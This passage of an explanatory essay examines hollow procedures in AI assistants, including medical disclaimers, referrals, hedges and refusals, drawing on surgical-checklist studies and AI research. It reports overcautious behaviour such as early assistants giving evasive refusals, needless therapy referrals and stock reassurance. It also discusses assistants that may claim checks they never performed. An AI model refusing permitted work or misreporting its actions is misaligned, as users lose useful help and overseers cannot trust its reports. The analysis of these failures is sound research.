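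A form can fail this test and still be useful. An assistant could usefully add the referral from OpenAI's approved reply about dizziness to every answer on the subject, because readers can check it against their own symptoms. Surgeons use the checklist for every operation because nobody knows in advance which team is about to operate on the wrong side. The test works well for forms meant to give information about a particular case, but badly for routine precautions. An assistant can also pass it with warnings that reach the right people but are too vague to act on.

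### Do outcomes get worse without it?

Researchers could take an assistant's finished answers, remove the procedural part from a copy of each, and give each user one version or the other at random. If users of the shorter version did just as well, the procedure would be empty in those cases.

The main difficulty is that some warnings prevent rare harms. Suppose a warning reduces the rate of serious harm from 2 in 1,000 users to 1 in 1,000. Researchers would need about 23,500 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. A trial with 500 users would almost certainly fail to detect it, even though the warning halves the rate of harm. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand how much extra harm they would tolerate from removing the warning, and call it an empty procedure only if the results rule out a larger increase.

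A short trial of removing a form can also make the form look more useful than it is. People used to seeing warnings may assume they are safe when one is missing, so they might do worse at first but adjust after a few weeks.

In surgery, researchers have mostly tested checklists by adding them rather than removing them. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. The hospitals did not assign the checklist at random, so other changes could have contributed. The researchers kept the study under a year because surgery was unlikely to become that much safer on its own in that time.

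The province of Ontario later required the checklist in all its hospital operating rooms. Urbach and colleagues reported in 2014 that neither deaths nor complications fell significantly after the hospitals adopted it. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results elsewhere. In one American study of 6,935 operations, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 percent, while the overall infection rate hardly changed, going from 3.13 to 2.96 percent. The checklist may have helped colorectal patients in particular, but the study covered seven specialties, and the more groups researchers examine, the more likely it is that one will improve by chance.

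The two famous results do not necessarily conflict. Each of the eight hospitals in the 2009 study had a local project leader, learned where its own care fell short, and trained its staff. A hospital that adopts a checklist because the government requires it may do less of this. The Ontario study is good evidence about the effect of adopting the checklist across a whole province, but weaker evidence about its effect when a team uses it carefully.

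### Does anyone act differently?

A warning or a checklist can only help if somebody does something different because of it. At the eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56 to 83 percent. The checklist encouraged staff to give the drugs in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were frequent, and three of the hospitals had to change where they gave them. Earlier studies had shown that well-timed antibiotics prevent infections, so this is a plausible way for the checklist to have helped.

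Haynes and colleagues tracked six such steps, including the antibiotics, a sponge count and an examination of the patient's airway. The results from individual hospitals show how misleading it can be to judge a procedure by a few measured actions:

| Hospital | All six steps performed, before and after | Patients with complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 94.1 → 94.2 percent | 11.6 → 7.0 percent |
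| Site 5 | 0.0 → 0.0 percent | 21.4 → 5.5 percent |
| Site 6 | 1.4 → 18.1 percent | 10.1 → 9.7 percent |
| Site 7 | 46.7 → 92.1 percent | 12.4 → 8.0 percent |

At Site 1, the team was already performing nearly all the steps, yet complications fell by 40 percent. The improvement may have come from the new introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, or from a Hawthorne effect, in which people do better because they know someone is studying them. Complications fell just as clearly when no observer was in the room, but the staff still knew about the study. At Site 5, no patient ever received all six steps, but well-timed antibiotics rose from 30 to 96 percent. The middle column alone would suggest that the checklist did nothing at either hospital.

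The obvious measure of an assistant's advice, how many users follow it, can be misleading. Suppose that 40 percent of the 1,000 people in the earlier example would see a doctor anyway, and that this rate is the same for serious and non-serious problems. A blanket referral raises the rate to 60 percent in both groups, which sends 20 more people with serious problems to a doctor, along with 180 others who did not need to go. A referral that lists specific symptoms raises the rate to 70 percent among the serious cases and lowers it to 30 percent among the rest, which sends 30 more people with serious problems and saves 90 others a trip. Total visits rise from 400 to 600 with the blanket referral but fall to 340 with the specific one, so someone who counted only visits would prefer the blanket referral.

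Zhou and colleagues' capital-city game avoided this problem because it scored each choice by whether relying on the AI was right. But a game is easier to score than a medical decision, and people may read a warning more carefully in an experiment than they would at home. It is easier to ask people what they intend to do than to find out what they did, but many who say they will call a doctor never do.

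### Did anyone do what the words report?

Some procedures consist of reporting an action. A nurse ticks a box to report having confirmed the patient's allergies, and an assistant writes "I have double-checked the figures" to report having repeated a calculation. To check such a report, researchers need a record of what happened that doesn't come from whoever made the report.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) used video and audio recordings of 45 gynecological operations in Copenhagen. According to the medical records, the teams had completed 89 percent of the checklist items, but the recordings showed that they had completed only 47 percent. Every team held the first two of the three checks at the right time, so an audit that recorded only whether those two took place would have found full compliance.

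Other hospitals have found gaps of very different sizes between recorded and observed checklist compliance. In *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading*, Brown, Bermingham and colleagues report that their hospital's documents showed 100 percent compliance, while observers found 3.5 percent. *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, from Patient Safety Solutions, describes an American hospital where the reported rate was 97.6 percent, but audio recordings showed precise execution 73.6 percent of the time.

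Some of the variation may come from how researchers count. A team that performs each of 28 items 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would score 90 percent if researchers count individual items but only about 5 percent if they count operations in which the whole list was completed. Møller and colleagues also counted an item only if someone said it aloud, so a nurse who silently checked an allergy bracelet got no credit. That rule is fair for a checklist meant to get people talking, but it means that the 47 percent figure understates how many of the facts somebody had checked.

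People who fill in a form often have a reason to make it look complete. Turley and Brindle (2026), in *Mining the Gap*, note that in ordinary audits the person who reports compliance belongs to the team under review and may be under pressure to report good results. They discuss a study of 212 vascular procedures by Rennie and colleagues, who also found a gap between reported and actual compliance and suggested that habitual use of the checklist may have turned into ticking boxes for the administration. In *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, a researcher at a hospital in a low-income country watched a nurse fill in the checklist during an operation and put it on top of a cupboard. The nurse had spoken only to one of the surgical residents, and quietly.

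Even a spoken check can be empty. In a study by Muensterer and colleagues, a pediatric surgeon secretly introduced errors into the check before the incision, such as the wrong name or the wrong side of the body. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Timeout procedure in paediatric surgery* (2021), the teams missed almost half of these errors. A recording would show the teams saying all the right words. Planting errors is therefore a stronger test than watching, and researchers can use it on an assistant by giving it a flawed solution to check.

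A developer can easily verify an assistant's claims about actions that leave a record, such as running a program or searching a database, by checking the log. Reconsidering an argument leaves no such record, so the developer has to plant errors and see whether the assistant finds them. Checking whether the assistant did what it said isn't possible for statements that report no action, such as "I am not a doctor". Such a check also can't show that an action was worthwhile, because an assistant might really check a sum three times when the first check was enough.

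### What does it crowd out?

A hollow procedure is procedural ritualism only if it makes the model do the task worse, so researchers also need to measure how much the required form harms the answer. They could ask a model to answer within a fixed length, with and without the form, and have experts list the useful facts that appear in one version but not the other. They could also time how long readers take to find the main advice. Readers would be slow to find it in the previous section's medical answer, where the advice to call 911 comes late.

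The surgical checklist takes little time. In Copenhagen, the first check typically lasted 1.8 minutes and the other two about 40 seconds each, while the median operation took 2 hours and 41 minutes from the patient's arrival to departure. The more likely problem is inattention, since a team that has to confirm more things might listen less closely to each. However, *No signs of check-list fatigue* reports that when surgical teams in three Swiss hospitals added a second briefing during the operation, the briefing they already held beforehand improved in quality. The study compared teams before and after the change, so something else that happened in between might have caused the improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that each new procedure weakens existing ones.

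An experiment on single answers can miss some of the harm. If an assistant attaches a warning to every answer, readers may learn to skip its warnings, including a later one that matters. To detect this, researchers would have to follow users over time, giving some frequent warnings and others only occasional ones, and compare how the two groups respond to an important warning. An experiment can also overstate the harm, because the words that a disclaimer replaces may have been padding too.

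### Rules with no direct use

All five tests check for a benefit in or near the case at hand. A rule might have no such benefit and still help a group maintain its other rules. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) makes this argument about "silly rules", which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, unlike important rules such as those against harming people. Dress codes and greeting rituals may be silly in this sense.

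One possible explanation for silly rules is that they give people more chances to see whether a group enforces its rules. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a group takes its rules seriously. Members obey any given rule 90 percent of the time if the group is serious and 50 percent of the time if it isn't. After seeing one person obey a rule, the newcomer should raise the estimate to 64 percent. After seeing ten people obey, the estimate should be above 99 percent. The newcomer may rarely see someone have an opportunity to steal or injure another person, but can see whether ten people follow a dress code in one morning.

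Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a computer simulation. Groups with silly rules were better at keeping their members after a shock to people's beliefs about whether the group could enforce its important rules, provided that the silly rules were not too burdensome to follow. Köster and colleagues then studied groups of artificial agents that had to learn, by trial and error, both to obey rules and to enforce them. An early version of that work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), found that adding silly rules helped the agents do so. The final version is *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

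This is the best reason to hesitate before calling a procedure empty, because a trial that deletes one disclaimer from one answer could never detect such a benefit. But the argument holds only if following the silly rule is a small burden and those who follow it also tend to follow the important rules. The second condition is plausible for people in a community, where the same neighbors enforce both kinds of rule. It is less obvious for an assistant, which may produce a disclaimer by habit and make a dangerous mistake in the next sentence.

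One kind of evidence for this benefit in an assistant would be a link between dropping the disclaimer and breaking important rules. Suppose an assistant broke an important rule in 1 percent of the long conversations in which it kept adding its disclaimer, and in 10 percent of those in which it stopped. A missing disclaimer would then be a useful warning if somebody was watching for it. An assistant that never omitted the disclaimer would give no such warning, however often it broke the other rules.

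Researchers could also train two copies of a model on the same important rules, add a few silly rules for one copy, and see which copy follows the important rules better in unfamiliar situations. *Reading the Room* (2026) provides some of the materials for this experiment. Language models have to infer its 48 invented norms, some adapted from instructions such as "write in more than 400 words", from how a community behaves. Because the norms are unlikely to appear in the models' earlier training data, a model that follows them probably learned them from the community. Researchers could add an important norm to some of these communities and test whether the silly ones help the models learn it.

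Even if the benefit is real, it wouldn't justify every disclaimer. A developer who wants a regular sign that the assistant is following its instructions could choose one that doesn't get in the user's way, such as a marker that only the developer sees. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's constitution for its models, notes that fixed rules also make behavior predictable and easy to evaluate, though following them rigidly can lead to poor outcomes. A rule like "always add a disclaimer" is easy to check, but this benefits the developer, while the user has to read the disclaimer.

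### Did training on approval cause it?

A hollow form doesn't necessarily come from training on approval. The model may have copied it from example answers, the developer may have required it, or, as Lalitha and Claude propose, a heavily formatted prompt may have brought it out. Training on approval can also produce useful forms. Showing that a form is hollow therefore takes different evidence from showing that approval caused it.

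One kind of evidence comes from checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training. Researchers can put the same easy questions to each copy and count the empty disclaimers. The figures for two imaginary models might look like this:

| Checkpoint | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| After learning to predict text | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| After training on example answers | 35 percent | 10 percent |
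| After training on approval | 40 percent | 40 percent |

Both models end at 40 percent, so researchers could not tell them apart by studying the finished assistants. Most of Model A's disclaimers came from the example answers, while most of Model B's appeared during training on approval.

Comparing checkpoints has some pitfalls. The earliest checkpoint doesn't reliably answer questions, so its figure depends heavily on how researchers prompt it. Later checkpoints may write longer answers, which have more room for a disclaimer. Developers may also change several things in the same stage, for example by adding new safety examples alongside the raters' comparisons. Checkpoints show when a form appeared, which narrows down the possible causes but doesn't identify which one is responsible. Outsiders can compare checkpoints only if the developer releases the intermediate ones.

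Better evidence would come from training runs that differ only in the instructions to raters. Researchers would start with one model and one set of paired answers. They would randomly assign each rater one of two sets of guidelines, identical except that one includes an instruction to reward epistemic humility, as OpenAI instructed its labelers to do for InstructGPT. Each group's choices would be used to train a separate reward model, which would then be used to train a separate copy of the assistant. Because training results vary by chance, the researchers would need to repeat each run several times. If empty hedges appeared in 30, 34 and 38 percent of answers from three runs under one set of guidelines, and in 33, 37 and 41 percent under the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

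A clear difference would show that the instructions matter. Even without one, rater approval could still be causing the empty hedges, because raters may like hedges without being told to, or the reward model may amplify a slight preference. Researchers could check this by adding a third set of runs that continue training for just as long but reward only correct answers to questions with known solutions. If empty hedges increased under both sets of guidelines but not in these runs, approval would be the likely cause.

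In all of these comparisons, researchers have to count hollow forms separately from useful ones. An instruction to reward humility might increase hedging both on questions with obvious answers, such as what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball, and on questions the model often gets wrong. A developer who removed the instruction to reduce the needless hedging would also lose some of the useful hedging.

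## Disclaimers, hedges and referrals

Newer AI models attach far fewer disclaimers to their medical answers than older ones did. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found an explicit disclaimer in 26.3 percent of answers to medical questions from a model released in 2022, but in only 0.97 percent of answers from models released in 2025. If training on approval simply taught assistants to look careful, the rate should not have fallen.

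### How the disclaimer disappeared

Sharma and colleagues collected 500 questions like those patients type into search engines and online symptom checkers, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medicines, mental health, and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked each model every question three times. They searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They did not count advice to consult a doctor.

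The answers were all collected within a few weeks, so the years in the results are the models' release years. The 2022 figure of 26.3 percent comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which used disclaimers very unevenly. They appeared in 80.7 percent of its answers on mental health, 27.3 percent on symptoms, 13.7 percent on emergencies, 9.6 percent on test results, and 0.3 percent on medicines and their interactions. The 2022 figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions, and would have been close to zero in a study of drug interactions alone.

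Comparing models from the same company gives firmer evidence of a decline. OpenAI's rate fell from 26.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5 for GPT-4, 14.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. Google's dropped later and more steeply, from 57.2 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, released in 2024, to 2.1 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash a year later.

The researchers also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and reported that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which gives rates of 26 to 69 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A simple average of the individual rates for 2025 is about 10 percent. The results for GPT-4o are clearer, with its rate on mammograms falling from 11.7 percent in the May 2024 version to 1.7 percent in August and zero in November. These were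 updates of one model within six months, so a change in how OpenAI trained them seems a more likely cause than a large improvement in medical ability.

Outsiders can only guess at the reasons for such changes. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies competing for users may drop disclaimers to win more trust. Reward models that score hedged answers lower, like those described earlier, could also make disclaimers rarer without anyone intending it.

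Developers have also discouraged unnecessary caveats in their published guidelines. OpenAI's Model Spec lists "excessive hedging" and disclaimers among an assistant's annoying habits, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude counts "adding needless caveats" as a familiar failure of over-caution. But Anthropic published that constitution in January 2026, after Sharma and colleagues had finished their tests. OpenAI also asks for a concise disclaimer on medical matters, so its Model Spec doesn't explain a disclaimer rate of zero.

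### Referrals to a doctor are still common

Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted referrals as well as disclaimers. They took 1,000 messages that patients sent to doctors on online consultation sites and kept the 227 in which someone described undiagnosed symptoms in words alone and had not yet seen anybody about them. A physician and a psychologist rated 77 of these as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high.

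In July 2025, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each answered all 227 messages, which produced 908 answers. GPT-4o then rated every answer by the strongest caution it contained:

| Level | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | No disclaimer or referral |
| 2 | A general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor" |
| 3 | A conditional referral, such as "see a doctor if it gets worse" |
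| 4 | An explicit referral, such as "make an appointment with your GP" |
| 5 | An urgent referral, such as "seek medical attention immediately" |

About 97 percent of the answers contained a referral of some kind. The referral was explicit or urgent in 88 or 89 percent of answers from three of the models and in 74 percent of DeepSeek-V3's.

Both studies tested Grok 3. It gave no disclaimers in answer to Sharma and colleagues' questions, but made an explicit or urgent referral in 89 percent of its answers to Reis and colleagues' patients. The questions differed, but much of the contrast comes from what the researchers counted. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, an answer that tells a dizzy user which symptoms mean they should see a doctor has no disclaimer unless it also says that the assistant isn't a doctor. Assistants have almost stopped saying that they aren't doctors, but they nearly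 always tell users to see one. Neither study tracked referrals across generations of models, so it isn't known whether referrals have replaced disclaimers or were always this common.

Smaller studies show that such rates change easily. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* found disclaimers or referrals in 1.3 percent of GPT-4o's answers about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness, with one prompt and in around 70 percent with another. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* found explicit disclaimers in 96.9 percent of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, although late versions of the same model no longer included them for mammograms.

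*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of back pain, found that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in every answer to a written question but in none of their answers about images. Each model was given only five image questions, so the exact rates are unreliable. But given these results, we can't safely say that medical disclaimers have disappeared in general.

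### Do the warnings go to the right people?

Referrals partly follow need, which the previous section suggested checking. All four models in Reis and colleagues' study made stronger referrals for more urgent messages. The models told users to seek care urgently in 213 answers, and only 15 of those went to people with low-urgency problems. Of the 160 answers to high-urgency messages, only 4 lacked an explicit or urgent referral.

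The models referred users too freely in low-urgency cases. The study defined the 77 low-urgency messages as ones for which online advice was sufficient at first, yet at least 177 of the 308 answers to them, or 57 percent, told the user to see a doctor. The paper doesn't report this minimum, but it can be calculated from the figures given. Across all the messages, 135 answers had no explicit or urgent referral, and 4 of these concerned high-urgency cases, so at most 131 concerned low-urgency cases.

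GPT-4o also made no urgent referral for at least 19 of the 40 most urgent messages, since it made only 23 in total and 2 of those were for low-urgency messages. When nearly every answer recommends a doctor, people who need one today can tell only from how urgent the recommendation is. Some of the missing urgent referrals may be acceptable, because the high-urgency group included people who needed a timely visit but not an emergency room.

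These figures depend on GPT-4o's ratings, which agreed only moderately with the ratings two physicians gave to 240 of the answers. The physicians often rated answers as conditional referrals ("see a doctor if it gets worse"), and GPT-4o did so less often. Some answers that GPT-4o rated as explicit referrals may therefore have told patients when to see a doctor, in which case the true share of blanket referrals is lower than 57 percent.

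Models were less consistent in adding disclaimers where they were needed. In Sharma and colleagues' study, models added them more often for high-risk images than for low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo included one for 34 percent of mammograms overall but for 52 percent of those most suggestive of cancer. With written questions, however, disclaimers appeared across all models in 14.1 percent of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 4.8 percent of answers about emergencies. Disclaimers were also an unreliable sign of bad advice. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional patients with acute eye problems and found almost no linear correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 added a disclaimer and how often its advice was potentially harmful.

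There is little sign that referrals displace advice. In Reis and colleagues' data, the strength of the referral had almost no correlation with the length of the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the shortest answers, averaging 215 words, and made the most urgent referrals. The researchers didn't judge the medical advice, though, so a short answer might have left out something the patient needed.

An unnecessary referral mostly takes up the patient's time and a doctor's appointment. It is procedural ritualism only when the rest of the answer is of little use, but Reis and colleagues' scale would give the answer a 4 whether or not the rest was useful.

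### Do hedges follow the model's uncertainty?

Disclaimers describe the assistant in general, while hedges concern particular claims. Hedges are informative if the model's hedged answers are wrong more often than its unhedged ones.

Much of the evidence suggests that models hedge too little and express unwarranted confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes several earlier studies. Ulmer and colleagues found in 2025 that models prioritize sounding helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty. In a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues, models that explained their reasoning reported an average confidence of 94 percent, regardless of the explanation's quality. Eikema and colleagues found that models used hedging words inconsistently, but further training improved this, so the problem doesn't seem to be permanent.

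The same summary describes a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues that better fits the idea of a learned manner. Models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user's wording was anxious. The user's anxiety doesn't change the odds, and someone frightened about a test result may especially need to know them. The models had apparently learned to associate an anxious tone with answers that don't explain probabilities.

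### What hedges do to readers

Even badly placed hedges might do some good if they remind people to check. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, separated this effect from the effect of good placement by placing hedges at random. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. One group saw no hedges. For two other groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). Everyone could search the internet.

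| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points, although they carried no information about which answers were wrong. The impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1 percent of the hedged answers and 23.0 percent of the plain ones. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, so a model trained on users' ratings could learn to drop them.

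The benefit depended on how bad the AI was, since people who saw no AI answers did better than those who saw unhedged ones. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by about 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held for other systems, hedging at random would help users of an assistant that is right less than roughly 70 percent of the time and harm users of a better one. For impersonal hedges, which lowered accuracy by about 12 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15 when it was wrong, the threshold would be about 57 percent. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, and people may react differently to an assistant they have learned to trust. But they suggest how the same indiscriminate hedge could begin as a useful norm and become an empty procedure as models improve.

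More precise signals of doubt don't always work better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks at several levels of detail. Marks on individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces, made people agree with the AI more often. Marks on the relations stated in an answer made people click fewer links and run fewer searches, and these people reported relying more on the AI, including on its account of its own uncertainty. People can therefore rely on a hedge instead of checking the answer, even when the hedge is meant to prompt checking.

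### What fixed warnings do

Hedges can vary from answer to answer, but most disclaimers are the same every time. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a fixed disclaimer in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas and jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong. For one group, all the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.

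The analysis covered only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer. On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed correct advice 71 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent without it, and rejected wrong advice 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent. The disclaimer made people significantly better at telling good advice from bad, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. For another group, the researchers highlighted the words for which the model's output was least certain. People in that group rejected wrong advice 62 percent of the time but seemed to follow less of the correct advice too. None of the interventions clearly improved people's choices about the jars.

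Even a standard sentence can therefore help. Unlike "I am not a doctor", this one asked people to do something. They had also thought about each question before reading the sentence, and they saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect might not last, because people learn to ignore alarms that are usually unfounded.

*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) tested whether a disclaimer changes what people say they would do after receiving medication advice. Thirty-two people each put medication questions to four simulated voice assistants, all of which gave advice that could have been harmful. Half of the answers ended by saying that the information was no alternative to advice from a doctor. People said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 cases with the disclaimer, compared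 with 4 of 64 without it. The experiment was small, nobody was actually ill or had to make the call, and the assistants were much cruder than current ones. In interviews, some participants found the disclaimer reassuring and responsible. Others took it as legal cover for the company, or said they would stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time.

Warnings can also change what people think of an assistant without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout. A banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measure. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered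 trust in it. But compared with people who saw no banner, those who saw this warning were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to repair the relationship. The results are compatible with a small effect of the explicit warnings, but not a large one.

This experiment shows why a survey about trust is a poor test of a disclaimer. It doesn't show that medical warnings fail, because flattery may be harder to discount than a factual mistake. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a research review that separates doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully, and acting differently as a result. The review found that warnings about invented facts had weak and mixed effects, and that few studies had measured checking directly.

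### Should the disclaimer come back?

Sharma and colleagues argue that every medical answer should carry a disclaimer. Models now write fluently and with authority, they say, and users may mistake the result for advice that a clinician has approved. Even a highly accurate model can't replace a professional, and in an emergency a mistake or omission can have severe consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their chatbots don't replace professional care (The Washington Times, 2026), but a user worried about chest pain is unlikely to look for that statement. According to Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, the researchers also point out that no consistent, enforceable rule across jurisdictions requires these disclaimers, so companies can remove them at any time.

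Sharma and colleagues also found that models with higher diagnostic accuracy on images used fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. They regard this as a safety concern. The pattern could also be reasonable, since a more accurate model has fewer mistakes to warn about, or a coincidence, since newer models tend to be both more accurate and less inclined to disclaim. Nobody has measured whether patients came to more harm without the disclaimers, which researchers would need to know to decide between these readings.

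The usual reply is that people ignore a warning they see every time. There is little direct evidence of this for AI disclaimers, though it is plausible, and participants in Bickmore and colleagues' study predicted it of themselves. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports signs of it in a survey of 52 people, who rated how much a disclaimer had influenced their opinion of a short text. For texts about AI, a banner at the top scored 3.11 out of 5, slightly below the 3.12 for no disclaimer. But people who saw no disclaimer had nothing to rate, so their score above 3 suggests that the question didn't measure influence. Records of real conversations won't easily provide that evidence, because they show what users type next but mostly not what they believe or decide (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026).

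Frequent reminders might also do harm. University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding People They’re Talking to Chatbots May Be Ineffective or Even Harmful* (2026) describes an opinion paper arguing that policies requiring chatbots to keep repeating that they are not human could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it concerns mental health, the subject on which GPT-3.5 Turbo used disclaimers most.

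Sharma and colleagues partly anticipate the objection about repetition by proposing that disclaimers adapt to the severity of the case and the likelihood that the user will misunderstand. For the dizzy user, that might mean one sentence saying that the assistant can't measure blood pressure and that fainting or chest pain calls for urgent care.

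## Refusals and rules followed without regard to their purpose

A disclaimer usually leaves the rest of the answer in place, while a refusal replaces the answer. Developers first encountered needless refusals as a side effect of training and later began to train the wording of refusals directly.

### Assistants that recommended therapy

Early versions of Anthropic's assistant gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They often recommended therapy or professional help when a user expressed any displeasure. Anthropic had collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and its researchers concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not enough on helpfulness.

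Harmlessness was also easier to learn than helpfulness. A model can score very well on harmful requests just by recognizing them and replying "I can't answer that". Anthropic's data collection made this problem worse. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and then picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but not what a good reply would be. A good reply might explain what is wrong with the request and try to talk the user out of it, a skill the researchers called "hostage negotiation". The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of ordinary helpfulness requests in training.

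Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. After one objectionable message, the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. For new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to choose the more open and thoughtful of two equally harmless replies, so an evasive reply that would have counted as harmless before could now lose. Under these instructions, the older assistant's harmlessness rating fell in the later stages of training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. The researchers had also hired different workers, so the new instructions may not explain the whole change.

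When the researchers used an AI instead of crowdworkers to judge harmlessness, the assistant was almost never evasive. But when they trained it for too long, it began adding stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it clearly said no, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen. This is a mild case of ritualism, since the user did get an answer.

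Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and used 16 principles when they labeled answers. When the judge reasoned step by step, it usually gave its choice a probability near 100 percent, so they limited its probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which keeps the gap between two answers' scores small. These changes seemed to make the answers better and more varied, but they did not count how often the boilerplate appeared before and after.

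### Rewarding the right kind of refusal

OpenAI had a similar problem with its raters. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that some raters, when ranking replies to users who talked about self-harm, favored those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline. The number would not have helped a user in another country. A reply with a phone number probably looks more caring to a rater, who doesn't have to use the number. The paper doesn't report how many raters did this or whether a model learned the habit from them.

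Correcting such a preference can mean labeling the data again. Mu and colleagues instead wrote the desired behavior down as rules and had a language model check them:

1. Researchers decide what kind of reply each request calls for. It may call for compliance, for a "hard refusal" (a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help), or for a "soft refusal", which acknowledges the user's distress but declines to describe methods of self-harm.
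2. They break the reply down into propositions that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology", "states that it can't comply" and "criticizes the user's request or values".
3. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer.
4. Rules rank the combinations. When a request calls for a hard refusal, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above an answer with forbidden content.
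5. A program chooses a weight for each proposition so that the total reward puts sample answers in that order.

The total is

reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where φ is mostly the estimated probability of a proposition and w is its weight. Suppose the reward model scores a scolding refusal at 1.2 and a plain one at 1.0. Judgmental language has a weight of −2, and the grader puts its probability at 0.9 for the first answer and 0.05 for the second. The totals are then −0.6 and 0.9, so the plain refusal wins by 1.5. The program aims for a gap of at least 1 and would leave this pair alone.

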